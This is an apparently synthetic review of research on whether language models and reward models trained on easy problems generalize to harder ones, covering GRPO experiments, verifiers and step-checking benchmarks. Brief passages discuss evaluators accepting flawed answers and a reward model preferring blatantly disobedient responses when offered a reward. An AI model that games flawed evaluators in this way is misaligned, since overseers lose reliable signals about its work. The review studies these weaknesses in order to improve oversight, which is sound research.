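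Kordi and colleagues also point to the use of human difficulty. If human difficulty barely matches difficulty for models, the questions that people find easy will include many that models find hard, so training on them isn't really training on easy questions. This is plausible, but Hase and colleagues reported similar results when they sorted questions by the model-based measure. Their result is weak evidence that human difficulty isn't the whole explanation, because the measure came from only four models and the split was again coarse.

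A larger part of the disagreement may come from the papers' different baselines. If training on easy questions and training on hard ones each raised accuracy on hard questions by one point, Hase and colleagues would report that easy training recovered 100% of the gap, while Kordi and colleagues would report almost no generalization. Something like this seems to have happened with ARC, where Hase and colleagues found 96% to 100% recovery and Kordi and colleagues found gains near zero.

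The untrained models also differed. Llama-2-70b was a base model, trained to predict text but not to follow instructions, so it had much to gain from seeing how a task worked. On GSM8K as a whole, it scored 4.8% with no examples and 56.2% with eight. It cannot have learned school mathematics from eight examples, so it must already have had much of the ability. The models in the later paper had already been trained to follow instructions, which had probably brought out most of what they knew, so any further gain had to come largely from new skill. Easy examples may draw out existing ability well but add little to it.

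The remaining possibility is that the training method, not the gap in difficulty, caused some of the falls below the untrained baseline. Kordi and colleagues trained their models to imitate written answers, which can damage a model that already answers well. Fine-tuning on the solutions supplied with MATH made every model much worse, so they used correct solutions written by the models instead. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that Qwen2.5-7B scored 68.8% on MATH before training, 23.6% after fine-tuning on plain question-and-answer pairs and 74.0% after GRPO on the same training set. But imitation alone would not explain why the harm grows as the gap in difficulty widens.

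The amount of training may also matter. When Hase and colleagues fine-tuned a model, they made about 12 updates to a small set of added weights. Kordi and colleagues updated every weight in five passes through the data, which comes to about 750 updates for one bin of MMLU-Pro.

Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) compared training methods in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* Each task lists the steps of a job, how long each takes and which must come before others. The model has to find the shortest time in which the job can be finished if steps can run in parallel. The researchers measured complexity by drawing each task as a graph and adding up its points and links. They trained Qwen models on 802 tasks with a complexity of 14 or less and tested them on tasks that included more complex ones.

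Models improved on the harder tasks if they imitated a stronger model's reasoning, imitated their own successful reasoning or trained with GRPO, which helped most. Models that learned only from final answers did not improve. Accuracy still fell as complexity rose. This supports the view that the training method matters, although these tasks are a favourable case because the same procedure works for five steps or fifteen. When Lin and colleagues changed the presentation instead of the difficulty, training often failed to carry over. A model trained on explicit graphs and then given the same kind of problem in words just added up all the times.

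The starting model and the training method seem to explain more of the disagreement than the number of bins does. Repeating the ten-bin experiment with reinforcement learning would be the most informative test, but none of these papers does so.

### Reinforcement learning on easy and hard problems

The closest experiment to that test is another by Chen, Zhang and colleagues. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort MATH problems into five levels, from direct use of a basic rule at level 1 to reasoning from first principles at level 5. They then used GRPO to train separate copies of two Qwen2.5 models on each level, and tested every copy on new problems. The reported scores differ by multiples of 2.5 points, which implies 40 test problems per level. The counts and recovered shares below are calculated from the level 5 scores.

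| Training problems | 3B model: level 5 problems solved (of 40) | Gap recovered | 7B model: level 5 problems solved (of 40) | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | – | 20 | – |
| Level 1 | 13 | 40% | 20 | 0% |
| Level 2 | 14 | 50% | 19 | −100% |
| Level 3 | 18 | 90% | 20 | 0% |
| Level 4 | 19 | 100% | 22 | 200% |
| Level 5 | 19 | 100% | 21 | 100% |

The paper concludes that models trained on easier problems fail to generalize to harder ones, but its results for the smaller model are less negative. Training that model on the easiest level solved four more of the hardest problems, though a difference of that size could be due to chance. Training it on the middle level did nearly as well as training on the hardest (level 5), which is the most encouraging result here for mid-difficulty training. For the larger model, level 5 training gained only one problem, so the share of that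 gain recovered by easier training is not meaningful.

Both sets of scores are probably too high, because Chen, Zhang and colleagues used this same test to choose which saved version of each model to report. They also describe a wider gap for the larger model on level 5 problems, where it scored 64% after level 5 training and 52% after level 1 training. But those problems came from the level 5 training set, which the first of these two versions had already been trained on.

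Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, make a stronger case for training on hard problems. They measured the starting model's pass rate on each training problem, then trained with GRPO on a tenth of the problems, chosen by difficulty or at random. On GSM8K, Qwen3-14B gained 39.4 points when trained on the hardest tenth, 34.9 on a random tenth, 24.3 on problems near the median and 8.3 on the easiest tenth.

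Their explanation is that the model soon solves easy problems every time, after which those problems contribute nothing. For Qwen3-4B, 34% of training steps on the hardest problems had both right and wrong attempts, compared with 4% on the easiest. Llama-3.1-8B was weaker at the start, so even the easiest problems stayed useful longer, and the gains ranged only from 36.5 to 40.3 points.

This does not conflict with filtering for a pass rate between 20% and 80%. "Medium" in this experiment means near the median problem, not near a pass rate of 50%, and these models can still solve problems in the hardest tenth of a set of school maths problems. The gains are also suspiciously large. A model that gains 39.4 points must have started at 60.6% or lower, yet Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that the older and much smaller Qwen2.5-3B scored 83% on GSM8K without further training. Part of the gain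 probably came from learning to finish answers or present them in the expected form.

Pikus and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B on 15 problems from the 2025 AIME, giving it eight attempts at each. The model trained on the hardest tenth of examples solved six, and the untrained model solved five. They treat this as evidence that training on hard examples generalizes better to harder problems, but the two models differed by only one problem.

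In competitive programming, broad training improved results on ordinary problems but not on the hardest. Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *DRIVE*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model at Tencent. Reinforcement learning on 9,000 problems of mixed difficulty raised its score on the LiveCode 08-11 benchmark from 60.2% to 67.6%, but its score on 33 harder Codeforces contest problems fell from 11.5% to 10.2%. The full method shortened the broad training, then trained on the 72, 50 and finally 25 hardest problems in a small set. The resulting model scored 69.9% on LiveCode and 18.2% on Codeforces.

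The Codeforces gain is about two more problems out of 33, but the same pattern appeared in a larger model, which scored 15.5% at first, 12.3% after broad training, and 19.4% after the hard stage. Besides using harder problems, the hard stage raised the number of attempts per problem from 8 to 64, which makes a rare success much more likely to appear. Skipping the broad stage gave a worse result, 14.2%, so hard problems were not enough by themselves.

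Zhu, Cai and colleagues also tracked individual problems during ordinary training. Problems with a middling pass rate at the start improved fastest, while those with a low pass rate barely improved. In a run on four problems, the pass rates of two rose from around 20% to around 80% within 60 steps, but another stayed at 12.5% throughout, so progress on mid-difficulty problems did not carry over to every hard one.

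### Problems with a pass rate of zero

At the extreme, a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem it never solves. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports training a model on a task far beyond its ability, where the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps.

A measured pass rate of zero may only mean that the model had too few attempts. If its true pass rate on a problem is 1%, it will usually fail all of eight attempts, but it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) makes this point about training runs with eight attempts per problem. *POPE* (2026) therefore estimates solvability from up to 128 attempts. It allows up to 32,000 tokens per attempt, because cutting off long answers can make a solvable problem look impossible.

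Several methods from 2026 try to make such problems usable:

- *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) starts from problems that a model failed in all 64 attempts. Ordinary GRPO on them brought little or no improvement, so the method rewrites them in formats that are easier to answer.
- *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (2026) mixes expert solutions with the model's own reasoning and trains on the result before reinforcement learning begins.
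- *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) uses self-play, in which a model also produces its own practice problems. It solved close to 10% of 1,346 problems that a standard reinforcement learning run had never solved.

The self-play result shows that problems left unsolved under one method can still become solvable. It somewhat overstates self-play's advantage, because the researchers chose problems that the standard run had failed to solve, and a second standard run might have solved a few of them by luck.

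*MagicBeanStalk* (2026) examined 98 mathematics problems that a model had failed on every attempt and used the structure of their solutions to identify the skills required. When the prompt included help based on those skills, the model solved 78 of the problems at least once, and its average accuracy rose from zero to 46.9%. This tested prompting, not training, but it suggests that many of the problems were only slightly beyond what the model could solve without help.

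All these methods require a way to check answers to the hard problems, and some require a full solution. They can extend training to problems the model cannot solve, but only if someone can check the answers.

### Why results about answering do not settle judging

Hase and colleagues drew a conclusion about oversight from experiments on models that answer questions. If labels for easy questions can train a model to answer hard ones, developers may not need labels for hard questions during training. They would still need a way to tell which of the hard answers are right, and the experiments used an answer key for that.

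A solver's accuracy also doesn't measure how often an evaluator rejects correct answers or accepts wrong ones. A model that can no longer solve a problem might reject every answer it can't follow or accept every answer that reads smoothly.

On harder tasks, an evaluator faces harder problems and a different mix of answers, with fewer correct ones and possibly subtler mistakes. Having fewer correct answers lowers the evaluator's precision even if it is just as good at telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose it accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones at every level of difficulty. Then 82% of the answers it accepts are correct on problems that the solver gets right half the time, but only 33% are correct on problems that the solver gets right 10% of the time.

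An evaluator might stay reliable on problems it could not solve if their answers are easier to check than to find. Sun and colleagues reported in 2024 that evaluators trained on easy problems generalize to hard ones better than solvers trained on the same problems.

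## Reward models trained on easy problems and used on hard ones

Sun and colleagues ran one of the most direct tests of evaluators on problems harder than those they were trained on. They trained reward models on levels 1 to 3 of MATH, then used them on levels 4 and 5, both to rank solutions and to train solvers. They wanted to know whether people could supervise only the easier problems and still get a model that does better on the harder ones. The hard training problems therefore came without answers or solutions, as unsolved problems would.

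The solvers and evaluators were versions of Llemma, an open mathematics model from 2023, with 7 or 34 billion parameters. The solvers first learned to imitate solutions to easy problems from one of two datasets. In PRM800K, GPT-4 wrote the solutions and people labeled each step. In MetaMath, ChatGPT wrote the solutions and the step labels came from rollouts. The final test used MATH500, a standard sample of 500 problems. The reported percentages are consistent with a split of 238 easy problems and 262 hard ones, which the counts below use.

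Humans assigned the "easy" label, but the solvers' pass rates give a better idea of the gap in difficulty. With one sampled attempt per problem, the smaller solver got 28% of the easy test problems and 7% of the hard ones right, while the larger solver got 38% and 10%. On average, the easy problems were of middling difficulty for these models, and the hard ones fell below the lower limit of a 20–80% filter. This resembles the situation of the team with the new proof, except that every MATH problem has a short final answer that a program can check.

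### Three kinds of reward model

Sun and colleagues trained an outcome reward model on whole solutions. The solver wrote 32 solutions to each easy problem, and the researchers kept the ratio of right to wrong ones between 1:3 and 3:1. Like a pass-rate filter, this rule excludes problems the solver never solves. They also trained a process reward model on the step labels and a combined model on both kinds of example. The combined model scores each step and then the whole solution.

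Ranking solutions with a model that scores each step requires combining the step scores into one number. Sun and colleagues used the lowest step score for best-of-n and the product of the step scores for weighted voting. With either method, one low-scoring step gives the whole solution a low score. For example, if three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, the lowest score is 0.2 and the product is about 0.16.

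In one level 5 problem, a robot takes 2.5 hours to travel one kilometre and 90 seconds to go down a hallway, and the solver has to find the hallway's length. The most common answer was 36 metres, with 139 votes, and a typical solution reached it by mixing hours with seconds. The right answer, 10 metres, had 99 votes. The combined model scored one of the wrong solutions below 0.0001 and one of the right ones 0.74. The scores added up to 11.3 for 36 metres and 23.7 for 10 metres, so weighted voting chose the right answer.

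The outcome and process models ranked solutions about equally well, with the process model slightly ahead on hard problems. This may be because the outcome model had learned to judge steps anyway. Its scores agreed more closely with the process model's than with the final-answer labels it had trained on. The combined model beat both with PRM800K, but adding outcome examples made little difference with MetaMath, probably because rollout labels already depend on final answers.

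### Ranking answers to hard problems

In the main ranking test, the solver generated up to 1,024 solutions to each problem. The combined model, trained on PRM800K's easy problems, then either weighted the solutions' votes or chose one solution without a vote. The table gives the percentage of problems solved when all 1,024 solutions were used.

| Solver | Evaluator | Easy: majority vote | Easy: weighted vote | Hard: majority vote | Hard: weighted vote | Hard: best-of-n |
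|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 7B | 56.8 | 63.2 | 19.2 | 24.1 | 19.9 |
| 7B | 34B | 56.8 | 66.5 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 26.0 |
| 34B | 7B | 68.5 | 72.7 | 26.4 | 30.7 | 24.4 |
| 34B | 34B | 68.5 | 74.4 | 26.4 | 32.6 | 27.0 |

Weighted voting beat majority voting in every pairing. On the 262 hard problems, it solved about 13 more with the two small models, 16 more with the two large ones, and 23 more when the large evaluator scored the small solver's answers. The evaluators had not trained on level 4 or 5 problems, so some of their skill carried over to them.

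Sun and colleagues also conclude that evaluators generalize to harder problems better than solvers do, because weighted voting's advantage over majority voting was larger on hard problems. For the two small models, that advantage was larger only in relative terms. Weighted voting solved 26% more hard problems than majority voting and 11% more easy ones, but the gain in percentage points was smaller on hard problems (4.9) than on easy ones (6.4). Majority voting also weakens as problems get harder, because the right answer is less often the most common one. An evaluator could therefore have a larger relative advantage over majority voting on hard problems without being any better on them than on easy ones.

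The solvers did no worse on hard problems when trained only on easy ones. The small solver got 39 of the 262 hard problems right after imitating MetaMath solutions from levels 1 to 3, and 36 after imitating solutions from all five levels. With PRM800K, the counts were 32 and 26. The ranking tests used only evaluators trained on levels 1 to 3, so they show that an easy-trained evaluator helps, but not how much more an evaluator trained on all five levels would have helped.

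Best-of-n is a stricter test because the evaluator alone picks the answer. With the two large models, the top-scoring solution was right on 67% of easy problems and 27% of hard ones. When the small evaluator scored the large solver's solutions, best-of-n did worse than a majority vote on both easy and hard problems. The evaluator didn't cause all of these failures, since on many level 5 problems none of the attempts was right.

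Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they measured success mainly by gains from ranking, not by the accuracy of verdicts. An evaluator that scores every solution above 0.9, with correct ones slightly higher, ranks well, but a team can't use its scores to judge whether the top-ranked solution is correct.

An appendix reports how often the models' verdicts were correct on sets with equal numbers of right and wrong items, where guessing would score 50%. On whole solutions, the outcome model scored 71.7%, the process model 63.5% and the combined model 74.4%. On single steps, they scored 64.3%, 80.4% and 79.8%, respectively. Sun and colleagues do not split these results by difficulty or type of error. The small solver gets 93% of its attempts at hard problems wrong. If the combined model accepted 74.4% of the solver's right solutions to those problems and rejected 74.4% of its wrong ones, only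 about 18% of the accepted solutions would be right.

### Training solvers with the reward model

Sun and colleagues also used the process reward model to train the small solver with reinforcement learning. In PPO, an older method related to GRPO, the solver writes solutions and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In DPO, the solver learns from pairs of a better and a worse solution. The most relevant runs used questions from all five levels but had an answer key only for the easy ones, so the reward model was the only source of reward on hard questions.

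The table converts the reported percentages into hard problems solved, out of 262.

| Method | Training questions | Answer key covers | Reward model used | PRM800K | MetaMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | Easy | – | – | 32 | 39 |
| PPO | Easy | Easy | No | 37 | 40 |
| PPO | All | All | No | 28 | 35 |
| PPO | All | Easy | Yes | 39 | 42 |
| DPO | Easy | Easy | Yes | 32 | 42 |
| DPO | All | Easy | Yes | – | 28 |
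| DPO | All | All | Yes | 30 | 32 |

In the headline result, a solver with human supervision only on easy problems scored 34.0% on the whole test (170 problems), while the best earlier model, which had trained on all levels, scored 33.0% (165 problems). On the hard problems, the MetaMath solver rose from 14.9% (39 problems) to 16.0% (42 problems). Sampling error on a count of that size is about six problems, so a gain of three could easily be chance. The PRM800K solver started lower and gained seven problems.

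Even these small gains may not come from using the reward model on hard questions. PPO with easy questions and no reward model reached 37 and 40, two points below the best PPO result in each column. DPO with only easy questions reached 42 on MetaMath, matching the best PPO run both there and on easy problems. In that DPO run, the reward model never scored a solution to a hard problem. Answers to hard problems also had a small role in every run, because Sun and colleagues used accuracy on 500 other problems from all five levels to choose which saved version of each solver to test.

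The worst MetaMath result came from DPO on all questions, with an answer key for only the easy ones. The reward model supplied the whole reward on problems above its training range. The solver got 28 hard problems right (10.7%), 11 fewer than before reinforcement learning and 14 fewer than with DPO on easy questions alone. PPO used the same sources of reward without a similar drop.

Bad rewards may not be the main cause. DPO on all questions also did poorly with a complete answer key, scoring 32, so training on hard questions seems to have made the solver worse however it was rewarded. The paper also doesn't explain clearly how the 10.7% run used hard questions. Each solution's total was the reward model's score, between 0 and 1, plus 1 if the answer key confirmed the solution. Two solutions formed a pair only if their totals differed by more than 1. Without an answer key, the totals for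 a hard question can't differ by more than 1, so the rule as written would produce no pairs from hard questions. The run would then have trained on the same kind of pairs as DPO on easy questions, which did far better. The researchers presumably used a different rule for hard questions, but the paper does not give one.

PPO also did better with the reward model than with a complete answer key, scoring 39 versus 28 on PRM800K and 42 versus 35 on MetaMath. The key is right about final answers by definition, but a solver that gets 7% of hard problems right rarely earns a reward from it, and some of the solver's right answers come from faulty reasoning. A process reward model rewards sound steps in failed attempts, so the solver may learn more from it even when some of its scores are wrong.

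Scoring steps has its own weakness, as one of the paper's sample solutions shows. The problem is to find the surface area, in square inches, of a cube with a volume of one cubic foot. After PPO on PRM800K, the solver wrote in very short steps that the volume is 1, so the side is 1, so the surface area is 6. Each step is true in feet, but the solver never converts to inches, and the right answer is 864. The solver made the same mistake before PPO, in longer sentences. An evaluator that checks only whether each line is true could approve nearly all of this solution, because the error is a missing conversion.

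### The same test on programming problems

Sun and colleagues repeated the ranking test on APPS, a set of programming problems graded introductory, interview or competition. They trained Code Llama solvers and outcome reward models only on the introductory problems. The table gives the number of problems for which a program passed every test. The last column gives the number with at least one correct program among 16, which is the most any evaluator could achieve.

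| Model size | Grade (problems) | One attempt, no evaluator | Evaluator's pick from 16 | At least one of 16 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Introductory (100) | 11 | 19 | 39 |
| 7B | Interview (300) | 9 | 15 | 28 |
| 7B | Competition (100) | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| 34B | Introductory (100) | 21 | 30 | 44 |
| 34B | Interview (300) | 18 | 32 | 55 |
| 34B | Competition (100) | 1 | 3 | 8 |

These results are among the more encouraging for evaluators. On introductory problems, the grade it was trained on, the large evaluator found a correct program for 30 of the 44 problems that had one, while a random pick would have succeeded on about 19. On interview problems, which are one grade harder, it succeeded on 32 of 55, against about 16 for a random pick. It therefore improved on chance by at least as much on the harder grade.

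The competition results are too few to support any conclusion, since the difference between one and three solved problems could be luck. The paper also gives the small model's success rate for a single sampled attempt at introductory problems as 16% in one table and 11% in another. Even with the best evaluator, 97 of the 100 competition problems went unsolved, mostly because the solver had produced no correct program for the evaluator to find.

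### Verifiers that write out their checks

The reward models in these tests read a solution and return numbers without writing anything first. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) tested whether an evaluator does better if it writes out a check before giving its verdict. Their verifier, GenRM, receives a problem, a solution and a question asking whether the answer is correct. Its score is the probability it assigns to "Yes". In the version most relevant here, GenRM first checks the solution step by step in writing. It does this 32 times, and the final score is the average probability.

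To create training examples for the verifiers, the researchers gave Gemini 1.0 Pro a correct solution to each GSM8K problem and had it check solutions it had written. They discarded any checks that reached the wrong verdict, then trained Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters to write similar checks without seeing a correct solution. They also trained the verifiers to solve the problems, which improved their verdicts.

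In one group of tests, the solver had to sort a list of words or join their last letters. The verifier trained on lists of two to four words and judged answers for lists of five or six. Using the verifier's written checks to pick answers raised average accuracy from 5% to 45.3%, nearly as high as a perfect verifier would allow. These tasks suit the method unusually well because checking a longer list only takes more of the same steps, and because a program had written flawless checks for the training examples.

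MATH was a harder test because the verifiers had trained only on school word problems. Gemini 1.0 Pro solved 28% of MATH500 with a single attempt per problem. When the 9-billion-parameter verifier used written checks to pick the best of 32 solutions, accuracy rose to 44.6%. This verifier beat a conventional single-score verifier at every difficulty level. It also beat majority voting, which Sun and colleagues' reward models had not always done when they chose answers on their own.

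With written checks, five solutions were enough to match the single-score verifier's performance with 32, a 6.4-fold reduction. This doesn't necessarily save computing time, because at 32 checks per solution, five solutions require 160 written checks, while the single-score verifier reads each of its 32 solutions once.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the same verifiers on mathematics questions from MMLU. The last column below is calculated from their results.

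| Test | Single attempt | Single-score verifier | Written checks | Share of errors removed by written checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% | 55% |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% | 50% |
| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% | 16% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% | 25% |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise that the advantage of written checks over a single score grows with difficulty, from 0.5 points to 3.5. But the two college-level tests have only 100 questions each, so the 3.5-point advantage amounts to three or four questions. The verifier's total benefit shrinks much more clearly as problems get harder. It removed about half of the solver's errors on school mathematics and no more than a quarter on college mathematics. In the other tests, it removed 76% of the errors on GSM8K, where it had trained, and 23% on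 MATH. Some of this decline comes from problems the solver never got right, so it overstates how much worse the verifier became.

Written checks will probably carry over to harder problems better than a single score. A single-score verifier judges a solution in one pass, and it can do well in training by recognising patterns common in correct solutions to school problems, which may not hold for harder ones. A verifier that writes can redo the algebra, using skills it learned long before it trained as a verifier, and can write a longer check for a longer solution. The yes-or-no format alone seems to matter little, because a version of GenRM that answered without writing a check did about as well as the conventional verifier or slightly better.

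In one MATH example, a solution simplifies −1 + 3(x − 8)/2 to 3x/2 − 23/2, when the constant should be −13. The single-score verifier gave this wrong solution 0.827. The verifier that writes out its checks redid the step and found the mistake, but its average score over 32 checks was still 0.438, not far below 0.5. It gave two wrong solutions to school problems lower scores, 0.0015 and 0.25. Averaging removes errors that vary between checks, but not those the verifier makes every time. Redoing each step also helps less when a solution leaves out a case, because there is no wrong line to recompute.

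### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Good results on harder problems do not prove that an evaluator has learned the intended standard. *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) trained reward models on one kind of task and tested whether they could choose the better of two responses on another. Six of its 69 pairs of tasks went from easy to hard, with difficulty defined by how many English speakers could evaluate the task. This definition is closer to the team's problem than a pass rate is, because it concerns how hard a task is to judge.

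In one test, the researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model on easy Raven's matrices, the pattern-completion puzzles used in intelligence tests, and then gave it much harder ones. The paper reports the result as 75%, but describes this figure in one place as plain accuracy and in another as a share of the accuracy the model could reach if trained directly on the hard puzzles. On either reading, the reward model was right at most 75% of the time, while guessing would have scored 50%. The researchers chose 15 pairs for their final benchmark, partly because models generalized poorly on them. These included two of the other easy-to-hard pairs, one with general instructions and one with programs.

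Clymer and colleagues then wrote test cases in which following the instructions conflicted with other features of a good response. A reward model trained on ordinary instructions preferred blatantly disobedient responses when the prompt mentioned a $100 reward for disobeying. Across all 69 pairs of tasks, the LLaMA reward model picked the better response 66% of the time and the response that was more predictable to the original language model 70% of the time.

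Clymer and colleagues doubt that the reward models had just learned to prefer predictable text, because models trained on tasks where predictability was a good guide were only slightly more likely to rely on it later. They suggest that reward models may pick up on features common in the text they first learned from, such as a helpful manner. Larger models generalized better to tasks that were merely different or harder, but no better on average to tests designed to expose a wrong standard. Scores on a benchmark of harder problems could therefore improve steadily while the reward models still judged answers by the wrong standard.

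This matters more for training than for ranking. Clymer and colleagues point out that a reward model used to train another model has to generalize well in the worst case, which average accuracy on hard problems does not measure.

### Old models and saturated benchmarks

The evaluators in all these tests had between 2 and 34 billion parameters and came out in 2023 or 2024. GSM8K and MATH have since become too easy to separate leading models. After imitating easy MetaMath solutions, the 7-billion-parameter Llemma solved 29% of MATH500. In the experiment by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size from late 2024, scored more than twice as high on MATH before further training. For a solver that strong, many level 4 and 5 problems would fall within a normal training band, so they no longer test how evaluators perform on problems above it.

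Repeating the experiment on current models would require problems they solve less than a fifth of the time, an answer key, evaluators trained on all difficulty levels for comparison, and separate error rates at each level. Even then, the gap between the training problems and the hardest ones might differ in kind from the gap between levels 3 and 5. Level 5 problems mostly require more steps of the same school mathematics, while a new proof may depend on an idea absent from everything the evaluator trained on.

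The case for having reward models write out their reasoning before they judge has held up best. DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1, both from 2025, work this way. On the olympiad proofs in *Hard2Verify*, GPT-5, which reasons at length before answering, caught far more wrong steps than GPT-4.1, which does not. The two models differ in many other ways, so written reasoning may explain only part of that gap.

### Better repairs without better verdicts

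In 2025, Xie and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train CTRL, a critic for programs. They started from Qwen2.5-Coder, a 32-billion-parameter model that also served as the solver. The main test was CodeContests, a set of competition problems on which the solver's first program was right 7.9% of the time. One round of critique and revision raised this to 11.8%, and three rounds raised it to 15.2%. CTRL could not run the programs, yet one round of its critiques helped as much as critiques the untrained model wrote after seeing the test results.

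After the critic was trained with reinforcement learning, the solver repaired about 5% of its wrong programs in one round and broke about 11% of its right ones. Before that training, when the critic had only learned to imitate good critiques, the solver repaired about 4% and broke 38%. Much of the improvement therefore came from breaking fewer working programs.

Reinforcement learning improved the critic's verdicts far less. Xie and colleagues measured the verdicts with F1, which combines how often a given verdict is correct with the share of relevant programs it identifies, and averaged the scores for passing and failing programs. The original model scored 61.2%. Training it to imitate critiques based on real test results raised the score to 68.6%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 69.1%. CTRL's reward came from repairs, so training rewarded better verdicts only where they affected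 the repair.

After reinforcement learning, the critic's separate F1 scores are 93.2% for passing programs and 45.0% for failing ones, which cannot both be true of the solver's ordinary output. If 92% of programs fail and the critic scores 45.0% on those, its score on passing programs can't exceed about 19%. Either the labels are swapped or the scores come from a different mix of programs. Swapped labels would not affect the average, but without knowing which explanation is right, we can't work out how many wrong programs CTRL accepts on these problems.

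## Step checkers moved from school maths to olympiad proofs

Mathematics allows a more direct test of an evaluator than repairs or rankings do, because experts can mark the steps of a solution and compare their marks with the evaluator's.

### Finding the first wrong step

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 step-by-step solutions: 400 to problems from GSM8K, 1,000 to problems from MATH, and 1,000 each to problems from OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, two collections of competition problems that reach olympiad level. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. The evaluator must identify the first wrong step in each solution or report that there is none.

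One problem is to find n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The solver correctly subtracts 360 to get 208, but then claims that cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign. QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model acting as evaluator, tested the claim at 30°, found that the two sides had opposite signs, and identified that step as the error.

Zheng and colleagues chose the first error because the steps after it are ambiguous. If a solver finds x = 2 instead of 3 and then does valid algebra with the 2, experts can reasonably disagree about whether those later steps count as correct.

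Three experts with doctoral-level mathematics marked each solution, using a reference solution. If they disagreed, up to two more joined, and the researchers discarded any solution on which no three experts agreed. This removed about 30%, probably including many of the hardest cases, so the benchmark may understate how hard olympiad solutions are to check.

The score is 2ab/(a + b), where *a* is the share of flawed solutions in which the evaluator identifies the faulty step and *b* is the share of correct solutions it accepts. Later work calls this *balanced F1*, and it differs from the F1 score that Xie and colleagues used for CTRL. An evaluator that approves everything scores zero, because *a* is zero. An evaluator gets no credit for rejecting a flawed solution if it blames the wrong step.

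| Evaluator | Type | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Reasoning model | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Reasoning model | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 |
| GPT-4o | General model | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Process reward model | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | Process reward model | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
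| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | Process reward model | 50.4 | 33.4 | 13.8 | 15.8 |

Some process reward models were far less accurate on olympiad problems than on school maths. Skywork-PRM-7B located 62% of first errors on GSM8K but only 14% on Omni-MATH, and the share of correct solutions it accepted fell from 83% to 42%. Zheng and colleagues converted its scores into verdicts using a threshold set on GSM8K, but choosing the best threshold for Omni-MATH raised its F1 score there only from 21.0 to 23.1.

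OpenAI's o1-mini lost 11 points over the same range. But QwQ, which also reasons before answering, lost 27, about as many as GPT-4o. QwQ's loss came partly from rejecting correct solutions. It accepted 95% of them on GSM8K but only 55% on OlympiadBench.

Longer solutions explain some of these declines. Flawed solutions average 5.3 steps on GSM8K and 8.6 on Omni-MATH, so evaluators have more steps to search for the first error on Omni-MATH. Correct solutions also get longer. An evaluator with an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging each sound step would accept 77% of correct five-step solutions but only 63% of correct nine-step ones, even though it judges each step equally well.

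### Small checkers trained only on MATH

An evaluator trained on easier problems can avoid a steep drop in performance on harder ones. In *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, Sun, Du and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter process reward model on 50,000 steps from solutions to MATH problems. It scored 20.2 on OlympiadBench and 30.0 on Omni-MATH. Skywork-PRM-1.5B, which is the same size but was built from a newer model, scored 19.3 and 19.2.

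Sun, Du and colleagues describe this as strong generalization from easier to harder problems, but only the Omni-MATH lead is sizeable, and 30.0 is still a poor score. Another of their models is a better example. They trained it from the same starting point on PRM800K, whose human labels also cover only MATH problems, and it scored 34.2 and 41.0 on the two olympiad sets. Oddly, it scored only 34.0 on GSM8K, which should have been the easiest.

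Pala, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards*, did better still with PRM800K and a 7-billion-parameter model, which scored 74.1 on GSM8K, 58.7 on OlympiadBench and 56.6 on Omni-MATH. Their model first predicts whether a step contains a mathematical error or an inconsistency, then uses those predictions to score the step. A version without the error-prediction stage did slightly better on both olympiad sets, so that stage doesn't explain the olympiad scores. They also tested a Llemma reward model from Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), which scored 43.1 on MATH and 33.4 on Omni-MATH.

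These models learned from human labels on MATH problems and kept much of their skill on olympiad problems. Several models that did worse had learned from labels that a program derived from final answers.

### Right answers reached by wrong steps

Zheng and colleagues selected equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers. The experts often found errors even in the solutions with right answers.

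| Problem set | Solutions with a right answer | Of these, with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 7 (3.5%) |
| MATH | 500 | 94 (18.8%) |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 (32.2%) |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 (51.8%) |

Solutions that reached the right answer through a wrong step were more common on harder problems for all the solvers. The experts counted missing conditions and missing justifications as errors, as well as false statements. Less than 1% of solutions had a wrong answer but no wrong step.

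An outcome reward model trained on final answers therefore gets labels that are nearly all correct on school problems, but on problems like those in Omni-MATH, more than half the solutions labelled "good" would contain an error. Pass rates also overstate how often a solver reasons correctly. If a solver reaches the right answer to one of these harder problems in half its attempts, the problem sits in the middle of a 20–80% pass-rate band, but only about a quarter of the attempts would be sound throughout.

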